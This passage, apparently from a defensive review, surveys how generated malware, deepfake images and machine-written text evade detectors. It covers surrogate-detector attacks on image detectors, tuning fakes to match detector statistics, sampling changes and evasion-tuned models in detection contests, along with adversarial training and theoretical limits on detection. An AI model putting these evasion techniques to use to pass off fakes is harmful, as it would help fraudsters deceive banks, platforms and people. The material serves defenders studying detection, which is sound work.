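*MalGEN* (Saha and Shukla, 2025) studied new programs instead of rewritten ones. Eight small open models produced 977 programs from 120 descriptions of attacks, and 45.7% of these triggered no detections on VirusTotal. The researchers ran the programs on an isolated computer and recorded the programs' requests to the operating system. Seven classifiers trained on the recorded behaviour of ordinary malware caught 84% to 93% of other ordinary malware but 63% to 76% of the generated programs.

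So the malicious behaviour remained partly visible, even though the detectors had no samples from the generators. But the comparison with antivirus engines makes the classifiers look better than they are, because the best one wrongly flagged about 5% of genuine programs (calculated from the reported figures), which would be intolerable on an office computer.

Some of the generated programs may also be less harmful than their label suggests. Their most common behaviours included reading system information and listing files, which many legitimate programs also do. Neither malware study retrained a detector on the new programs, so the studies measure how much detection worsens but don't test whether training on synthetic attack samples restores it.

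### Imitating real attackers

*Break it, Imitate it, Fix it* (Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues, 2023) found that the effect of adding synthetic examples to a text classifier's training data depends on how those examples are made. The experiment used two collections of texts that people had written to fool a classifier. After each round, the collectors trained a stronger classifier for people to attack in the next. Sinha and colleagues trained on an early round plus synthetic examples, then tested on later rounds of human-written attacks.

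In one collection, the classifier has to decide whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither. Sinha and colleagues started with BERT-Large, trained on the 16,900 human attacks of the first round. They used two standard attack programs, TextFooler and BERT-Attack, to make synthetic examples by replacing words that influenced the classifier's decisions. Their own methods trained the text generator T5 on the first-round attacks to write more. One version imitates the attacks directly, and the other adds a small classifier that steers each word towards the intended answer. The table gives the accuracy in per cent.

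| Synthetic examples added | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1 | 32.5 | 29.4 |
| Word replacement (TextFooler) | 24.1 | 27.9 | 30.3 |
| Word replacement (BERT-Attack) | 35.1 | 29.0 | 31.3 |
| Direct imitation of ordinary examples | 22.9 | 28.1 | 29.4 |
| Direct imitation of human attacks | 48.2 | 39.1 | 40.2 |
| Steered imitation of human attacks | 50.1 | 43.4 | 39.9 |

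Word replacement lowered accuracy on the second round and barely changed it on the third. Generated imitations of human attacks raised accuracy on both rounds by about 7 to 11 points. The same generator did not help when it imitated ordinary examples, so the improvement came from the attacks it had learned from. The scores are low throughout because people had written these texts to fool classifiers.

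Steered imitation mostly recombined pieces of old attacks. For example, it combined a statement about population growth in Nassau County with one about the Crystal Mountain resort to make a new statement about population growth in Crystal Mountain. These recombinations still helped against attacks that the generator had never seen.

The benefit was small on the other collection, which consisted of hate speech. Steered imitation raised the AUROC on the last round from 0.77 to 0.79, a gain about as large as the variation between runs. Direct imitation did not help on later rounds.

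The method also needs a fair number of real attacks. When the generator learned from only 100 or 200 of them, accuracy on later rounds was about the same as or lower than with no synthetic examples. With 500, accuracy improved on the third round only, and with 1,024 it improved on both later rounds. The classifier had already trained on the whole first round, so a defender who had only 1,000 attacks in total might do worse.

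### Choosing which attacks to generate

A bank that wants to train a phishing filter should start with recent attacks, such as the emails its customers reported last month, and use a generative model to write variants of them. The variants need to keep the attacker's aim but change the approach. Some should make the request politely and without urgency, because PhishingV3 missed emails like these.

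Someone should check a sample of the variants, because a message that has lost its malicious purpose becomes a harmless email labelled as an attack. The check can be fairly lenient, since Sinha and colleagues found that their direct imitations helped even though only 39% had the right label.

How often samples fool the current filter is a poor measure of their value for training. TextFooler's examples fooled the original classifier 96% of the time, compared with less than 80% for the imitations, but only training on the imitations clearly helped against later human attacks.

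The bank also needs to train the filter on harmless emails written by the same models. Otherwise the filter may learn to treat fluent machine-written prose as a sign of fraud and start blocking emails from honest customers. As with images, samples from several generators are safer than a large batch from one.

The bank should run the final test on real emails, both phishing and genuine, that arrived after training. Even that test gives little evidence of how the new filter will perform against attackers who change their approach once it is running. Sinha and colleagues did not ask people to attack their improved classifiers, and the later rounds in their test had been written against other models.

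## Attackers who customise the generator or test against the detector

A fraudster whose fake fails may alter the generator so that its output no longer matches the samples the defender trained on. He may also test his fakes against a detector and send only those that pass. The defender can then retrain, and the fraudster can respond again.

### Thousands of variants of a few models

*An Analysis of Recent Advances in Deepfake Image Detection* (Abdullah, Cheruvu and colleagues, IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2024) reports that the sharing sites CivitAI and Hugging Face offered more than 3,000 user-made variants of Stable Diffusion in February 2024. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) counted 232,164 items published on CivitAI by January 2025, of which 4% were complete models and 94% were adapters such as LoRAs, which work only with a complete model. *Deepfakes on Demand*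 (2025) reports more than 50,000 text-to-image models on Hugging Face.

An adapter takes little effort to make because it can learn a face or a style from a small set of pictures. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) cites a count in which 15% of CivitAI's items targeted real people. Sites that share adapters still rely heavily on uploaders' descriptions to moderate them, so a defender can't tell from the listings alone what each adapter does.

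Abdullah and colleagues tested eight published detectors on such variants, including CNNSpot and the detector that Ojha and colleagues built on CLIP. They first retrained the detectors on genuine pictures and on images from Realistic Vision, a popular variant of Stable Diffusion 1.5. They used the captions of genuine pictures as prompts, so the two groups showed similar subjects. Seven of the detectors then caught between 84% and 99% of new Realistic Vision images. (The eighth works only on faces.)

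The researchers then generated 1,000 images with each of 16 other variants of Stable Diffusion 1.5, eight made with LoRAs and eight by retraining the whole model. They chose variants that change how a picture looks, for example its sharpness or brightness, and leave its subject alone. To compare the detectors they used the relative loss,

loss = (R₁ − R₂) ÷ R₁,

where R₁ is the detection rate on Realistic Vision and R₂ the rate on the new variant. A detector that falls from 90% to 60% has lost a third.

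The average loss ranged from 20% for DCT, a simple detector that looks for patterns in an image's frequencies, to 54% for the worst network. Ojha and colleagues' detector lost 43% on the LoRA variants. Most of the detectors did badly even though the defender had a model closely related to every attacking model, since all 17 descend from the same base.

DCT alone caught 71% of the images from the 16 variants. Flagging an image when either DCT or the CLIP detector classified it as fake raised this to 90%, but 17% of the flagged images were genuine. If the test had equal numbers of genuine and fake images, the combination wrongly flagged about 18% of the genuine ones, which is too many for any bank to accept.

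Newer detectors do better on customised generators. Shahjahan, Ben Hamza and colleagues (2026), in *On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors*, tested D³, a 2025 detector, on images from the same 16 variants without retraining it. D³ averaged 85% accuracy on the fully retrained variants and 76% on the LoRA variants, compared with 82% on Realistic Vision itself. Its lowest accuracy, 69%, was on a LoRA that only sharpens the picture.

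The 2024 paper also concluded that features from a general-purpose image network are not enough alone. *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (2026) gives reason to doubt that this still holds. A detector built on DINOv3, a more recent network of this kind, averaged an AUROC of 0.995 across generators after training on fakes from Stable Diffusion 1.4 alone. Its developers got the best results by adapting the network with a LoRA, the same technique that hobbyists use on generators. But an unseen generator is an easier test than one tuned to escape detection.

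### How a detector's score can guide a generator

A fraudster who can see a detector's score can alter his fake, keep the changes that make it look more genuine to the detector, and repeat. If he has the detector's weights, he can calculate which changes would help. Without them, he can submit items and see the results. If he has no access, he can build a stand-in detector from public parts and hope that whatever fools it also fools the real one. GANs learn in a similar way, and PROBE used a detector's mistakes to steer a generator to help the defender.

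Abdullah and colleagues studied the attacker with no access. Their generator was StyleCLIP, which edits a picture of a face according to a written request, such as adding glasses. They built three stand-in detectors on public image networks and adjusted the generator to reduce

γ · (penalty for looking fake to the stand-in) + δ · (distance from the original picture),

where γ and δ set the balance. As in PROBE, the second term keeps the pictures usable.

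All eight detectors had trained on images from the attacker's original StyleCLIP, so the defenders had the full advantage of sharing a generator. The attacker never sent the detectors an image. With the strongest stand-in, five of the eight still lost more than 70% of their detection rate. DCT, which had coped best with customised models, lost 88%. Ojha and colleagues' detector lost the least, 12%. Each adversarial image took about 39 seconds on a rented chip, so $10 paid for around 840.

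Some of these figures are uncertain. When Shahjahan and colleagues repeated the attack, DE-FAKE, another detector built on CLIP, lost 40% instead of 80%, and Patch-Forensics, the detector for faces, lost 73% instead of 41%. They could not resolve the discrepancy with the original researchers. The count of five out of eight is unchanged, because DE-FAKE's loss falls below 70% and Patch-Forensics's rises above it.

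The attack was also easier than what many fraudsters must do, because it did not have to preserve the person's identity. That doesn't matter for an invented person's profile picture, but a thief who wants to open an account in a customer's name needs that customer's face.

### Repairs and new attacks

Defenders can respond by building the detector on a stronger network than the attacker's. Abdullah and colleagues built one on a network trained on two billion captioned images, and each of the three attacks lowered its detection rate by less than half a per cent. A software incompatibility prevented them from testing the same network as the attacker's stand-in for the detector. It is therefore unclear whether the detector resisted the attacks because its network was better or because the attacker did not have that network.

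Adversarial training is the more common defence. The defender makes or collects fakes designed to fool the detector, then trains the detector on them. The researchers did this with three detectors, then let the attacker retrain the stand-in on the same fakes and produce new ones. Gram-Net, which looks at texture, lost 47% to the first attack and 3% to the second. The loss fell from 12% to 1% for the CLIP detector and from 41% to 16% for Patch-Forensics. The researchers warn that a fraudster who made a very different kind of fake might do better.

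Developers of detectors were slow to take the attack into account. Shahjahan and colleagues tested seven detectors published in 2024 and 2025. None of the developers had checked their detector against the attack. Accuracy on the attack images ranged from 49% to 82%, and D³ scored highest. FIRE scored 100% on ordinary test images but 50% on the attack images.

Their own repair uses a statistic that the attack leaves mostly alone. The pattern left by upsampling appears as regular spikes in an image's frequencies. The attack makes the average and the spread of those frequencies look genuine, but some spikes remain. Kurtosis picks them up. For values x with average μ and standard deviation σ, it is the average of

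((x − μ) ÷ σ)⁴,

and the fourth power gives extreme values a very large weight. Take ten numbers, eight of them 0, one 5 and one −5. They have the same average and spread as five numbers of about 2.24 and five of about −2.24. But the first set has a kurtosis of 5 and the second a kurtosis of 1.

Shahjahan and colleagues added this and related statistics to five of the weakest detectors from 2024 and retrained them without any attack images. The table gives the loss in detection rate under the strongest attack. For DE-FAKE and Patch-Forensics, the first column shows the repeated measurement.

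| Detector | Loss before the repair | Loss after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| DCT | 88% | 10% |
| Resynthesis | 74% | 25% |
| Patch-Forensics | 73% | 59% |
| CNNSpot | 71% | 15% |
| DE-FAKE | 40% | 12% |

A more elaborate version raised D³'s accuracy on the attack images from 82% to 97%. Its training data, unlike that of the released D³, included some ordinary images from the attacker's generator. That explains little of the gain, because the same design reached only 85% with the average alone instead of all four statistics.

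The researchers then attacked their own repair in a preliminary test, tuning the fakes so that their kurtosis resembled that of genuine images. The repaired DCT detector lost about 30% of its detection rate. This was far less than the earlier 88% loss, but the new statistic protected the detector less once the attacker knew about it.

### GREATER: training against a simulated attacker

A defender can also simulate many rounds of attack and defence before releasing a detector. *Iron Sharpens Iron* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes GREATER, which trains a detector of machine-written text together with a simulated attacker. The attacker makes small edits to machine-written texts to get them classified as human.

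The attacker cannot see inside the detector and can only submit texts and read the verdicts. For each text, a small network first estimates which words matter most to the verdict. The attacker then replaces those words one at a time, checking the verdict after each replacement, and stops when the detector is fooled or the allowance of edits runs out. Next, it restores every original word that it can without losing the verdict, so the finished text stays close to the original. The detector trains on both versions, with both labelled as machine-written. The penalty for the pair is

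−log P(correct label for the original) − log P(correct label for the edited text).

If the detector gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 for the original text and 0.2 for the edited text, the penalty is 0.11 + 1.61, so nearly all the correction comes from the edited text. The same step also updates the attacker, so the detector trains on easy edits early and harder ones later.

Li and colleagues compared a detector trained on a fixed set of edited texts with one trained alongside an improving attacker. They tested both on paraphrased text, which neither had trained on. After six rounds of training, paraphrasing got 34% of texts past the first detector but only 3.5% past the second.

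GREATER also held up against other attacks it had not trained on. The attack success rate is the share of machine texts that a detector recognised before an attack but missed afterwards. Across 16 tests with other people's methods, including typing errors, words in other languages and automatic synonym replacement, this rate averaged 42% against an ordinary detector and 3% against GREATER (calculated from the reported figures). A detector trained on one kind of edit had a lower attack success rate than GREATER for that kind (4.6% compared with 8.9%), but paraphrasing succeeded against it 55% of the time.

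GREATER's own attacker still fooled the trained detector 46% of the time, compared with 97% for the ordinary detector. It needed an average of 191 queries against the trained detector and 63 against the ordinary one.

The effect of GREATER's adversarial training on false positives is hard to judge, because the attack success rate counts only machine texts. A detector that labelled every text machine-written would have a perfect score of zero. Li and colleagues give no false-positive rate for English, but their results allow a rough estimate for German and Urdu. In German, GREATER's accuracy was 72.9% and its F1 score 77.8%. If about half of the test texts were machine-written, it wrongly flagged roughly half of the human ones. The same calculation gives about two-thirds for Urdu. The ordinary detector was slightly worse in both languages, so the errors probably come from the change of language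 and not the adversarial training. Anyone who wants to use GREATER still needs to measure its false positives first, on human texts of the kind it will classify.

The machine texts in these tests came from models such as ChatGPT and Dolly, which are now old. The results are better evidence of how well the training method resists edits than of how it would perform on text from late 2026.

### Contests between generators and detectors

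In the tests so far, the same researchers disguised the text and tried to detect it. In the Voight-Kampff contest, different teams do each job. Teams organised by the ELOQUENT lab submit disguised machine text, and teams organised by the PAN workshop submit detectors (Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of PAN 2026*). PAN's teams hand in finished software, which the organisers run in a sealed environment. The 2025 deadline was 26 May (PAN, 2025, *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2025*). The detector teams did not know which disguises they would face, so their software had to work on the first attempt.

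Detectors easily beat attackers in 2024. Each detector received two texts, at least one of them human-written, and had to pick the human one. The top team's AUROC was 0.961 (*GenAI Content Detection Task 3*, 2025). The best attack had a fool rate of just 0.049, where 1 would mean that it fooled the detectors every time, and only one of four entries did better than unaltered text from GPT-3.5 (Galat and Rizoiu, *UTS at ELOQUENT 2026 Voight-Kampff*, 2026).

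In 2025 the best attack's fool rate was 0.654. Galat and Rizoiu attribute this to cleverer attacks, since the same generators had been available the year before. But the rules had also changed, and detectors now had to judge each text by itself, which is harder than choosing between two. The winning detector, a large language model trained on disguised text, still scored 0.989 out of 1 for resisting the attacks, so the attack that beat most detectors did little against the best one.

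Galat and Rizoiu then tested how long the 2025 attack would have stayed effective by applying it to text from four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. A RoBERTa detector trained on the contest's data was almost perfect on ordinary text, but the attack fooled it 57% to 99% of the time, depending on the model. After they retrained a larger RoBERTa on attacked texts, the attack worked at most 2.5% of the time.

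Retraining seems to have made the detector worse at catching undisguised text. The reported differences imply that it missed between half and three-quarters of such text from the same models. A defender who tested it only on the old attack would have seen the improvement but not this failure.

For 2026 the two researchers looked for attacks that would survive retraining, and their entries took the top five places. Their best entry produced text unlike anything in the detector's training data and fooled a retrained detector at a rate of 0.798. They expected that adding to the training data about 1,000 human-written passages in a similar style would push this below 0.20, but it rose to 0.846. The test covered only 20 topics and one generator, so the small rise means little, but the expected fall clearly did not happen.

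Imitating the human texts in the detector's training data failed almost completely, with a fool rate below 0.01. The retrained detector had learned to handle such texts well, and was vulnerable mainly to texts unlike them. Three other detectors, trained only on the contest's data, caught about four in five of the texts from the best attack, but were much weaker against some disguises that the retrained detector caught every time. Running both kinds of detector would close many of these gaps, but the defender would have to deal with the false positives of both.

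*Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab* (2026) describes a contest entry that used a small open model, Llama 3.2, tuned to evade detection. It finished behind Galat and Rizoiu's five entries, which used unmodified commercial models. The team published its tuned model, so fraudsters can use it without doing the tuning themselves, and defenders can train a detector on its output.

*Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026) reports that clues tied to particular generators separated human and machine text well in training but never appeared in texts from another domain. The team dropped them and entered a detector that relies on general measures such as vocabulary variety.

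### Who moves last

Moving last helps a side most when it does something new. Abdullah and colleagues' attacker responded to adversarial training with more fakes of the same kind, and the detectors withstood them. Galat and Rizoiu moved last with a different kind of text and got most of it past a detector trained to withstand the previous year's attack. Defenders also benefit from novelty. GREATER resisted paraphrasing because its simulated attacker kept changing during training, while training on a fixed set of edits was much less effective.

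Keeping a detector secret does not remove the threat. Abdullah and colleagues' attack was effective without any access to the detectors. The strength of GREATER's attacker hardly changed when its stand-in model was trained on different data from the detector. Li and colleagues also tested it against GPTZero, whose workings are private, and it succeeded every time, with an average of 43 queries.

Limiting queries to the detector does more. GREATER's attacker fooled the ordinary detector 97% of the time when it could see the detector's answers and 69% when it could not. A public website that scores text gives an attacker as many answers as he wants. A bank's upload page gives him fewer, since it returns one verdict per application and the bank can block an account after a few rejections. Fraudsters can spread their attempts over many stolen identities, but each failed attempt uses one up.

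Computing costs little for both attackers and defenders. Shahjahan and colleagues retrained the DCT detector in a day, which would cost about $26 at the $1.10 an hour that Abdullah and colleagues paid. Their improved D³ took over two weeks on a faster chip, which would cost a few hundred dollars or more. Cao and colleagues took 6 to 28 hours to retrain their detectors on PROBE's images. A bank could easily afford any of this retraining.

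The bank's bigger problem is time. It has to notice that it is missing fakes, collect examples, retrain the detector, check for false positives and get the new version approved. Suppose this takes two weeks, and a fraudster needs one day to make a variant that gets past each update. The detector is then up to date for one day in every 15. If the bank took only two days, the detector would be up to date for one day in three.

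An outdated detector still catches some of the new fakes, though how many depends on what the fraudster changed.

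## The limit on detection as generators improve

Retraining a detector helps only while the fakes still differ from genuine items. Developers train generators to imitate genuine data, and *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* (2025) points out that nothing prevents the imitation from becoming arbitrarily close. If a generator produced every possible image exactly as often as cameras do, an image would carry no evidence of its origin. *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection* (Aczel, Vettor and colleagues, 2025) proves that a detector could then do no better than always naming the more common class, which catches no fakes when fakes are rare.

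Real generators fall short of this, so the practical question is how much a detector can do with a small remaining difference.

### Total variation distance

Statisticians measure that difference with the total variation distance, or TV. It is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of items. If M(x) is the probability that the machine produces item x and H(x) the probability that a human does, then

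TV = ½ · (sum of |M(x) − H(x)| over all possible items x).

TV is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when no item could come from both.

Suppose people open 50% of their emails with "Hi", 30% with "Hello" and 20% with "Dear", while a language model uses these greetings 30%, 30% and 40% of the time. The total variation distance (TV) is half the sum of the absolute differences (0.2, 0 and 0.2), which is 0.2. The best rule based on the greeting alone flags every "Dear". It catches 40% of the model's emails and wrongly flags 20% of the human ones, a balanced accuracy of 0.6. In general, the best possible balanced accuracy is (1 + TV) ÷ 2.

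Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned this into a limit on AUROC:

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2.

At any threshold, the texts that a detector flags form a set, so its detection rate can exceed its false-positive rate by at most TV. Averaging this limit on the detection rate over all false-positive rates from 0 to 1 gives the formula. For the greetings, the formula limits AUROC to 0.68, and the best achievable AUROC is 0.63.

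A detector can catch 90% of machine texts while flagging 1% of human ones only if the total variation distance between the distributions of human and machine text is at least 0.89. If that distance is 0.2, no detector can catch more than 21% of machine texts at the same false-positive rate.

### Longer texts and many items

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that a detector seldom has to judge a single sentence. It may have a long article or hundreds of posts from one social media account. Each sentence adds a little evidence, so as long as the distributions of human and AI-generated text differ at all, enough independent sentences will separate them almost perfectly.

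The Bhattacharyya coefficient, BC, makes this easy to calculate. It is the sum of √(M(x) · H(x)) over all items, which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with nothing in common. It limits TV from both sides,

1 − BC ≤ TV ≤ √(1 − BC²),

and for several independent items the coefficients simply multiply.

If the Bhattacharyya coefficient between human and machine sentences is 0.95, the total variation distance (TV) for one sentence is at most √(1 − 0.9025), or 0.312. This limits the best AUROC to 0.763 and the best balanced accuracy to 0.656. At a 1% false-positive rate, a detector would miss at least two-thirds of the machine sentences. Over 50 independent sentences, the coefficient falls to 0.95⁵⁰, or 0.077, so TV is at least 0.923 and the best balanced accuracy is at least 0.961. By a related inequality, the best detection rate at 1% false positives is at least 85%.

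The number of sentences a defender needs to detect generated text grows roughly with 1/TV², where TV is the total variation distance between generated and human writing. If a generator halves that distance, the defender needs about four times as much text.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested the idea on real detectors. On news and encyclopedia passages, the AUROC of OpenAI's 2019 detectors and a commercial one rose from about 0.5 to about 0.9 as the passages got longer. A simple classifier scored 0.73 on single passages and 0.97 on pairs from the same source. That jump looks too large, because doubling the evidence should raise 0.73 to only about 0.81 if the scores are normally distributed. The researchers built the pairs by recombining passages, so the same passage may have appeared in both training and test pairs.

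Sentences in a real text depend on each other because they share a topic, an author and a tone, so the tenth sentence about a late invoice gives the detector less evidence than the first. If 50 sentences provide only as much evidence as ten independent ones, the coefficient is 0.60 and the best balanced accuracy is between 0.70 and 0.90. Chakraborty and colleagues extended their theorem to sentences that depend on each other within a topic, and found that detection needs more text as the dependence gets stronger. *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts* (2026) proves a similar result for machine texts that contain stretches of human-like writing.

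Some kinds of dependence limit detection however long the texts are. Suppose one prompt in five makes a model write exactly as people do for the whole text. TV can then never exceed 0.8, because a fifth of the model's texts are indistinguishable from human ones. Dependence can also help the defender, since a model may link its sentences in ways that people don't, even when each sentence alone looks human.

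The reply also assumes that the defender can collect many items and knows that they share a source. A platform investigating one busy account can do this, but a bank clerk with a single two-line message cannot. A fraudster can also deprive the platform of this advantage by spreading his messages over many accounts.

A defender can sometimes get better evidence instead of more of the same kind. Schnell (2026) points out in *Who Wrote This?* that the limit applies to a particular observation, such as a finished essay. A teacher can make a new observation by asking the student questions that someone who hadn't done the work would struggle to answer. A bank employee can do so by phoning the customer back on a known number.

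### The same argument for images

The mathematics behind both sides of this debate predates ChatGPT. Agarwal and Varshney (2019), in *Limits of Deepfake Detection*, treated the detection of GAN images as a choice between two distributions. They started from the smallest distance from genuine images that a given type of generator can reach, which they call the oracle error. If d is that distance, measured as TV for a single pixel, and an image has n independent pixels, the best detector's error is at most

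(1 − d²)^(n/2).

For an image of a million pixels and d = 0.01, this is about e⁻⁵⁰, which is practically zero. For d = 0.001 it is 0.61, which guarantees nothing. The generator therefore has to be extremely accurate to escape detection at high resolution, and Agarwal and Varshney suggest that people could demand high resolution before trusting an image. But they assumed that pixels are independent to simplify the problem. Neighbouring pixels are nearly identical, so a real photograph contains far fewer than a million independent pieces of evidence.

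Aczel and colleagues trained a separate diffusion model on each of 19 collections of small images, then trained and tested detectors on each model's output separately. On a set of medical scans, all the detectors became very accurate as the resolution rose from 32×32 to 128×128 pixels. Generated images were hardest to detect for the simplest collections, because the generators reproduced them almost perfectly. Small detectors also did badly on the most varied collections, but a larger pretrained network did well there. The small detectors therefore failed on varied images because they were too weak, not because the real and generated images overlapped too much.

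### What a shared generator changes

In the email example, a defender without the generator doesn't know that it overuses "Dear". If she guesses that "Hi" marks a generated email, her balanced accuracy is 0.4, worse than tossing a coin. With a few thousand emails from the generator, she could learn the right rule and raise her accuracy to 0.6. Another million wouldn't help, because no rule based on the greeting can do better than 0.6. Samples from the attacker's generator remove mismatch and so allow the detector to reach its maximum accuracy, but overlap determines that maximum.

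The best detection rule compares how probable a text is under the generator with how probable it is for a human writer. *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) proves that a test of this kind is optimal, under certain conditions, when the model is known. Sharing the weights lets a defender compute the first probability exactly, but nobody can compute the second. Schnell notes that a mathematician proving a lemma and a schoolchild taking an exam hardly draw on the same distribution. This helps explain why text detectors with plenty of machine-written samples still wrongly flagged so many human writers on unfamiliar topics.

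The attacker chooses the distribution that the defender has to detect. He can tell the model to use "Hi" in half its emails and "Dear" in a fifth, which makes the greeting useless as evidence. He can also change the sampling. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) reports results for 37 sampling settings, and changing only the repetition penalty, which discourages a model from reusing words, took strong detectors from a nearly perfect AUROC to about zero. An AUROC that low means the detectors still separated the two kinds of text but scored them in reverse, and a defender with the same model could have generated training samples at that setting.

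No theorem can guarantee detection of a completely unknown generator, because that generator might match human writing exactly. A guarantee needs some limit on how far the attacker can move from a model the defender knows. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (Li, Chakraborty and Tewari, 2026) sets such a limit by assuming that each new token comes from the known model with probability 1 − ε and from any source the attacker chooses with probability ε. This covers edited text, as well as a fine-tuned variant the defender has never seen, provided the variant gives every token at least 1 − ε times its original probability.

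They then compare the model with human writers. For each writer, they find the token and context where the model's probability exceeds the writer's by the largest factor. Let R be that factor for the writer whom the model resembles most. Detection is impossible, at any length, if

ε ≥ 1 − 1/R.

R is the largest ratio between the probability the model gives a token and the probability the writer gives it. If R is 1.25, the writer gives every token at least 80% of the model's probability, so an attacker who controls the other 20% of the tokens can add the words that the model underuses and reproduce the writer's distribution. If R is 10, the attacker has to control 90% of the tokens. When the attacker controls less than the required share, a suitable test makes fewer and fewer errors as the text gets longer, which agrees with Chakraborty and colleagues.

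The theorem assumes the defender has full knowledge of the model and of the range of human writers, which makes the boundary optimistic for a real bank, but it also assumes an attacker who replaces words perfectly, which makes the boundary pessimistic. The proof suggests a practical fix, capping how strongly any single token can count as evidence of a human author. In a test where human passages scattered at random replaced 20% of a machine text, the cap raised Binoculars' detection rate by 27 percentage points at a 5% false positive rate.

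### Are newer generators harder to detect?

Sadasivan and colleagues predicted that detection would get harder because more advanced language models would have a smaller total variation distance (TV) from human text. They could not measure TV directly because there are too many possible texts. Instead, they sorted tokens into five groups and compared how often sequences of groups appeared in web text and in GPT-2's output. The estimated TV fell steadily from the smallest GPT-2 to the largest. Grouping tokens discards most of the evidence, so the true distances are larger than the estimates. The GPT-2 models also had no tuning to act as assistants.

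Tuning seems to make models write less like humans. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compares human and model continuations of the same human-written openings. In every subject area, the human continuations shared the most phrases with a large collection of human text, followed by those from untuned models and then those from tuned models. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) found that tuning widened the gap in predictability between human and machine writing in at least 18 of 22 comparisons. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) also found that an untuned model, a version of Llama 3.1, came closest to human style. A more capable assistant can therefore write less like a human than an older, cruder model does. But a fraudster who downloads open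 weights can often choose the untuned version.

The most direct test of whether better generators are harder to detect is to train a detector on both strong and weak ones. Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) did this in *SnapJudge*, using scientific papers from before ChatGPT. They removed a proof or a paragraph from each paper, gave the rest to one of 15 language models (ten open and five frontier), and asked it to write the missing passage in the paper's style. All the detectors in the table were trained on passages from these 15 models. The figures are the percentage of machine-written passages caught at a 0.1% false-positive rate.

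| Detector | Prose, open models | Prose, frontier models | Proofs, open models | Proofs, frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 55.9 | 24.7 | 48.5 | 23.8 |
| Language model reading the text | 92.1 | 92.0 | 88.9 | 87.7 |
| SnapJudge (reads an image of the page) | 93.2 | 92.8 | 93.3 | 91.8 |

Text from the frontier models was much harder to detect for the simple classifier, which counts words and pairs of words, but hardly harder for detectors built on a language model with 27 billion parameters. The better generators seem to have lost the crude signs of machine writing but kept subtler ones that a stronger detector can learn. The larger detectors may have had an unfair advantage, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, because the underlying language model had probably seen many of the original human passages in training and may have recognised them.

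Whether a detector was trained on a new model's output matters more than how good the model is. In *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026), detectors trained on other GPT models struggled with essays by o4-mini and GPT-5. A detector trained on essays from all the models recognised essays from each one very well, so the others struggled because of a mismatch between their training essays and the essays they were tested on.

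Language models used as detectors without special training are slightly less accurate on newer text. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) compares three generations of models as both generators and detectors. The middle generation's accuracy as detectors fell from about 62% on older text to 58% on text from the newest models. Accuracy varied far more between detectors, from 48.5% for Qwen2-72B to 99.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Desai and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between a model's accuracy as a detector and its general ability across 61 models. Progress in language models has therefore helped detection as well as generation.

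These measurements cover ordinary output, mostly in passages of a paragraph or more. They provide little evidence about short messages or models tuned to evade detection. Light editing is also harder to recognise than full generation. Claude Fable 5.2 identified 96.5% of the texts that a model had both planned and written, but only 81.2% of those in which a model had written up, rewritten or polished a person's ideas.

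### Fooling people and fooling detectors

People are detectors too, so the total variation (TV) limit also applies to them. A generator whose output had a tiny TV distance from real data would fool everyone, but a generator that fools people doesn't necessarily have a tiny one. In DF26, a collection of talking-head videos, the clips that fooled people most were among the easier ones for some automated detectors. Likewise, limiting a language model to probable words removes blunders that readers notice, but it helped Grover detect its own articles.

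Human accuracy also varies with the choice of images. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, showed 165 people photographs and Midjourney pictures, and they were right 54% of the time. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, found an average accuracy of 85% on portraits by ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3. Pavão had picked difficult pictures, which probably explains much of the difference. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that the best general-purpose models now detect these portraits better than young adults do.

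Older people did worse in Kim and Kim's study, especially on phones, where accuracy fell by about 0.6 percentage points for each year of age. At that rate, a 70-year-old looking at a portrait on a phone would be about 24 points less accurate than a 30-year-old.
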